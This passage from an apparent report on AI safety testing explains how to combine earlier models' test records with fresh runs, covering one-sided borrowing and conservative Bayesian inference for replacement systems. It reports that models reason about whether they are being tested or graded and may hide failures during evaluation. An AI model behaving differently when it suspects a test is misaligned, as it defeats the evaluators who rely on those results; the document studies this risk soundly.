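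There is current evidence that models think about whether they are in a test. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about whether parts of its environment were real. It calls this "simulation awareness" and describes it as the main potential limitation of AISI's results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about things like how someone will grade it. In an update on 9 September, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

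Recognising a simulation may also make a model look more harmful. Souly and colleagues think that simulation awareness may have caused some of GPT-6 Astra's harmful actions, presumably because actions in a simulation have no real victims. They still consider the behaviour concerning. If GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, this could explain part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2%, rather than a greater tendency to cause harm. A tester who knows only the two rates can't separate these explanations.

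More realistic tests reduce the problem. AISI gave the software that ran its simulations extra tools and more chances to go back and correct mistakes that the model had noticed. But making a test more realistic also changes it, so results from the earlier version may no longer be comparable, and testers may be able to borrow less from them.

### Trend models and one-sided borrowing

If models change in a consistent direction, a tester could estimate the trend by using the time machine's chain to link each model to the next and adding a constant change per step. But there are few steps to estimate it from. On AISI's test, repeating the rise in log-odds from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would give a predicted rate of 72% for the next model, while a chain with no constant change would centre its prediction on 29%. One measured step isn't enough to tell which is better.

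Developers also read the results and try to fix what went wrong, which can reverse a trend. They may fix the behaviour in general, or only in situations like the test. OpenAI's system card now identifies which of its alignment evaluations the company built after training. This helps a tester judge whether a good result reflects a real improvement, because the model could not have trained on a test that didn't exist yet.

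A second remedy is to borrow only unfavourable evidence. The tester runs one analysis with the old results and one without, and reports whichever gives the higher probability of an unacceptable failure rate. In our main example, the old record is favourable, so the tester ignores it and needs as many fresh runs as without borrowing.

The rule makes a difference when the earlier model did badly. Suppose the earlier model failed 40 times in 2,000 runs, or 2%, and the developer says the new model fixes the problem. The table uses *w* = 0.5 for the analysis with history and Beta(1, 99) as the vague component.

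| Clean runs of the new model | Probability of a rate above 0.5%, fresh runs only | Probability with the old record included |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 300 | 14% | 15% |

After 100 clean runs, the old failures are still a reason for doubt. After 300, the robust mixture gives them almost no weight, so they don't permanently penalize a developer who has fixed the problem. When the observed disagreement sets the weight on old data, one more failure can lower the estimated probability of failure. This rule avoids that because both priors are fixed in advance, so one more failure always raises both probabilities, and therefore the higher of the two.

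One-sided borrowing saves no test runs on a good model, although saving runs is the usual reason for borrowing. It is still useful where the main danger is wrongly claiming that a model is safe. It doesn't solve the problem of models recognizing tests, because a model that hides its failures during testing can also pass enough runs to outweigh a bad record.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

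A third remedy is conservative Bayesian inference, the method from software engineering that reports the least favourable result compatible with an assessor's stated beliefs. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply it to a new system, such as emergency shutdown software for a nuclear reactor, that replaces an old one. They assume the following.

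- Both systems have the same job and work in the same environment.
- Test runs are independent, and they are representative of real use.
- The assessor can state a belief about the old system's failure rate, such as 99% confidence that it is at most 0.1%.
- The assessor can state a probability, *c*, that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

Here the least favourable result is the highest expected failure rate after the tests.

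Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is very pessimistic. If the old failure rate is exactly *p* and *c* is the confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one, the worst case is 1 − c(1 − p), because it assigns the remaining probability to a system that always fails. With *p* at 0.1% and *c* at 0.9, that is about 10.1%. A few runs without failures rule out such extreme cases. The table assumes 99% confidence that the old rate is at most 0.1%.

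| Clean runs of the new system | Worst expected failure rate, c = 0.9 | Worst expected failure rate, c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

The result never falls below 0.1%, however many clean runs there are. The worst prior puts most of its probability at exactly 0.1%, which is allowed because "no worse" includes "exactly as good" and "at most 0.1%" includes "exactly 0.1%". Littlewood and colleagues show that the limit disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the old system being free of faults. With 50% confidence that it is fault-free and *c* at 0.9, 10,000 clean runs bring the worst expected rate down to 0.0037%. An assessor can't do this if the old AI model has failed a test, since a single failure proves that the model isn't perfect.

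#### Why the old record is an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new system is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one. The table uses a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution for the old system's failure rate. We calculated the middle column, and the last column gives their result.

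| Clean runs of the new system | Expected failure rate with the old distribution as the prior | Worst expected failure rate when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 1,000 | 0.047% | 0.050% |
| 10,000 | 0.0083% | 0.0138% |
| 100,000 | 0.0009% | 0.0026% |

The reason is that a slightly improved bad system is harder to detect. A record of 1,000 clean runs would almost rule out a 1% failure rate. But if the improvement has lowered the rate from 1% to 0.15%, the system has a fair chance of passing all 1,000 runs, so the clean record is much weaker evidence against that rate. The worst prior replaces all high failure rates with one just low enough to pass the tests. The gap is small when there are few new runs compared with the old record, as in our example of 100 runs after 2,000, and grows as clean runs accumulate.

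The conservative answer can also require more testing than ignoring the old system would. With *c* at 0.9, Littlewood and colleagues need 100,000 runs without a failure to claim a failure rate of 0.0114%, while a conventional test with 99% confidence needs 40,394. With *c* at 1, they need fewer runs than the conventional test to claim a rate of 0.00263%, 100,000 against 175,000. The comparison is not exact, because their method bounds the expected failure rate and the conventional test gives a confidence limit.

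#### Applying the result to the AI example

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends this work from expected rates to confidence bounds, which our tester needs. We can apply the same reasoning to the model with 100 clean runs.

1. After 2 failures in 2,000 runs, there is a 99% probability that the old failure rate is at most 0.42%.
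2. With *c* at 0.9, at least 0.9 − 0.01, or 0.89, of the prior probability must be on new rates of 0.42% or less. The worst prior puts it exactly at 0.42%.
3. It puts the other 0.11 just above 0.5%.
4. The probability of 100 clean runs is 0.656 at the lower rate and 0.606 at the higher one.
5. The probability that the new rate exceeds 0.5% is therefore 0.11 × 0.606 / (0.11 × 0.606 + 0.89 × 0.656), or 10%.

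The first robust mixture gave 0.9% for the same data. The conservative answer is almost the same as the 11% doubt in the prior, because 100 clean runs barely distinguish 0.42% from 0.5%. Nearly all the reassurance therefore comes from the belief that the new model is no worse, and if *c* is 0.5, the answer rises to 49%.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest some ways to justify *c*. When programmers only fix faults, they improve the software more often than they make it worse, so 0.5 is a cautious value. Adding safety checks around an unchanged system could justify a higher value. A new AI model with new abilities resembles neither case. The observed failure rate on AISI's test rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, so a *c* of 0.9 for the next model would be hard to defend on that test, though it might be easier to defend on OpenAI's simulation.

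The assumptions that test runs are independent and representative of real use are also less secure for AI models. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses runs that may not be independent. Making tests representative may be harder, because people use language models in very different ways. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), which cites Littlewood and colleagues, makes this point in its title.

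A familiar system can fail in a new environment too. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding. Similarly, when an unchanged AI model is given new tools, the old results come from the same model under easier conditions.

Perhaps the best use of the method is to work backwards, as Littlewood and colleagues recommend, and calculate what an assessor would have to believe for a more optimistic analysis to be right. In our example, meeting the 5% limit requires a *c* of about 0.96 after 100 clean runs, and still about 0.94 after 370. A developer who wants to rely on the earlier model would have to explain, with evidence from outside the test, why there is at most about a 1 in 20 chance that the new model is worse.
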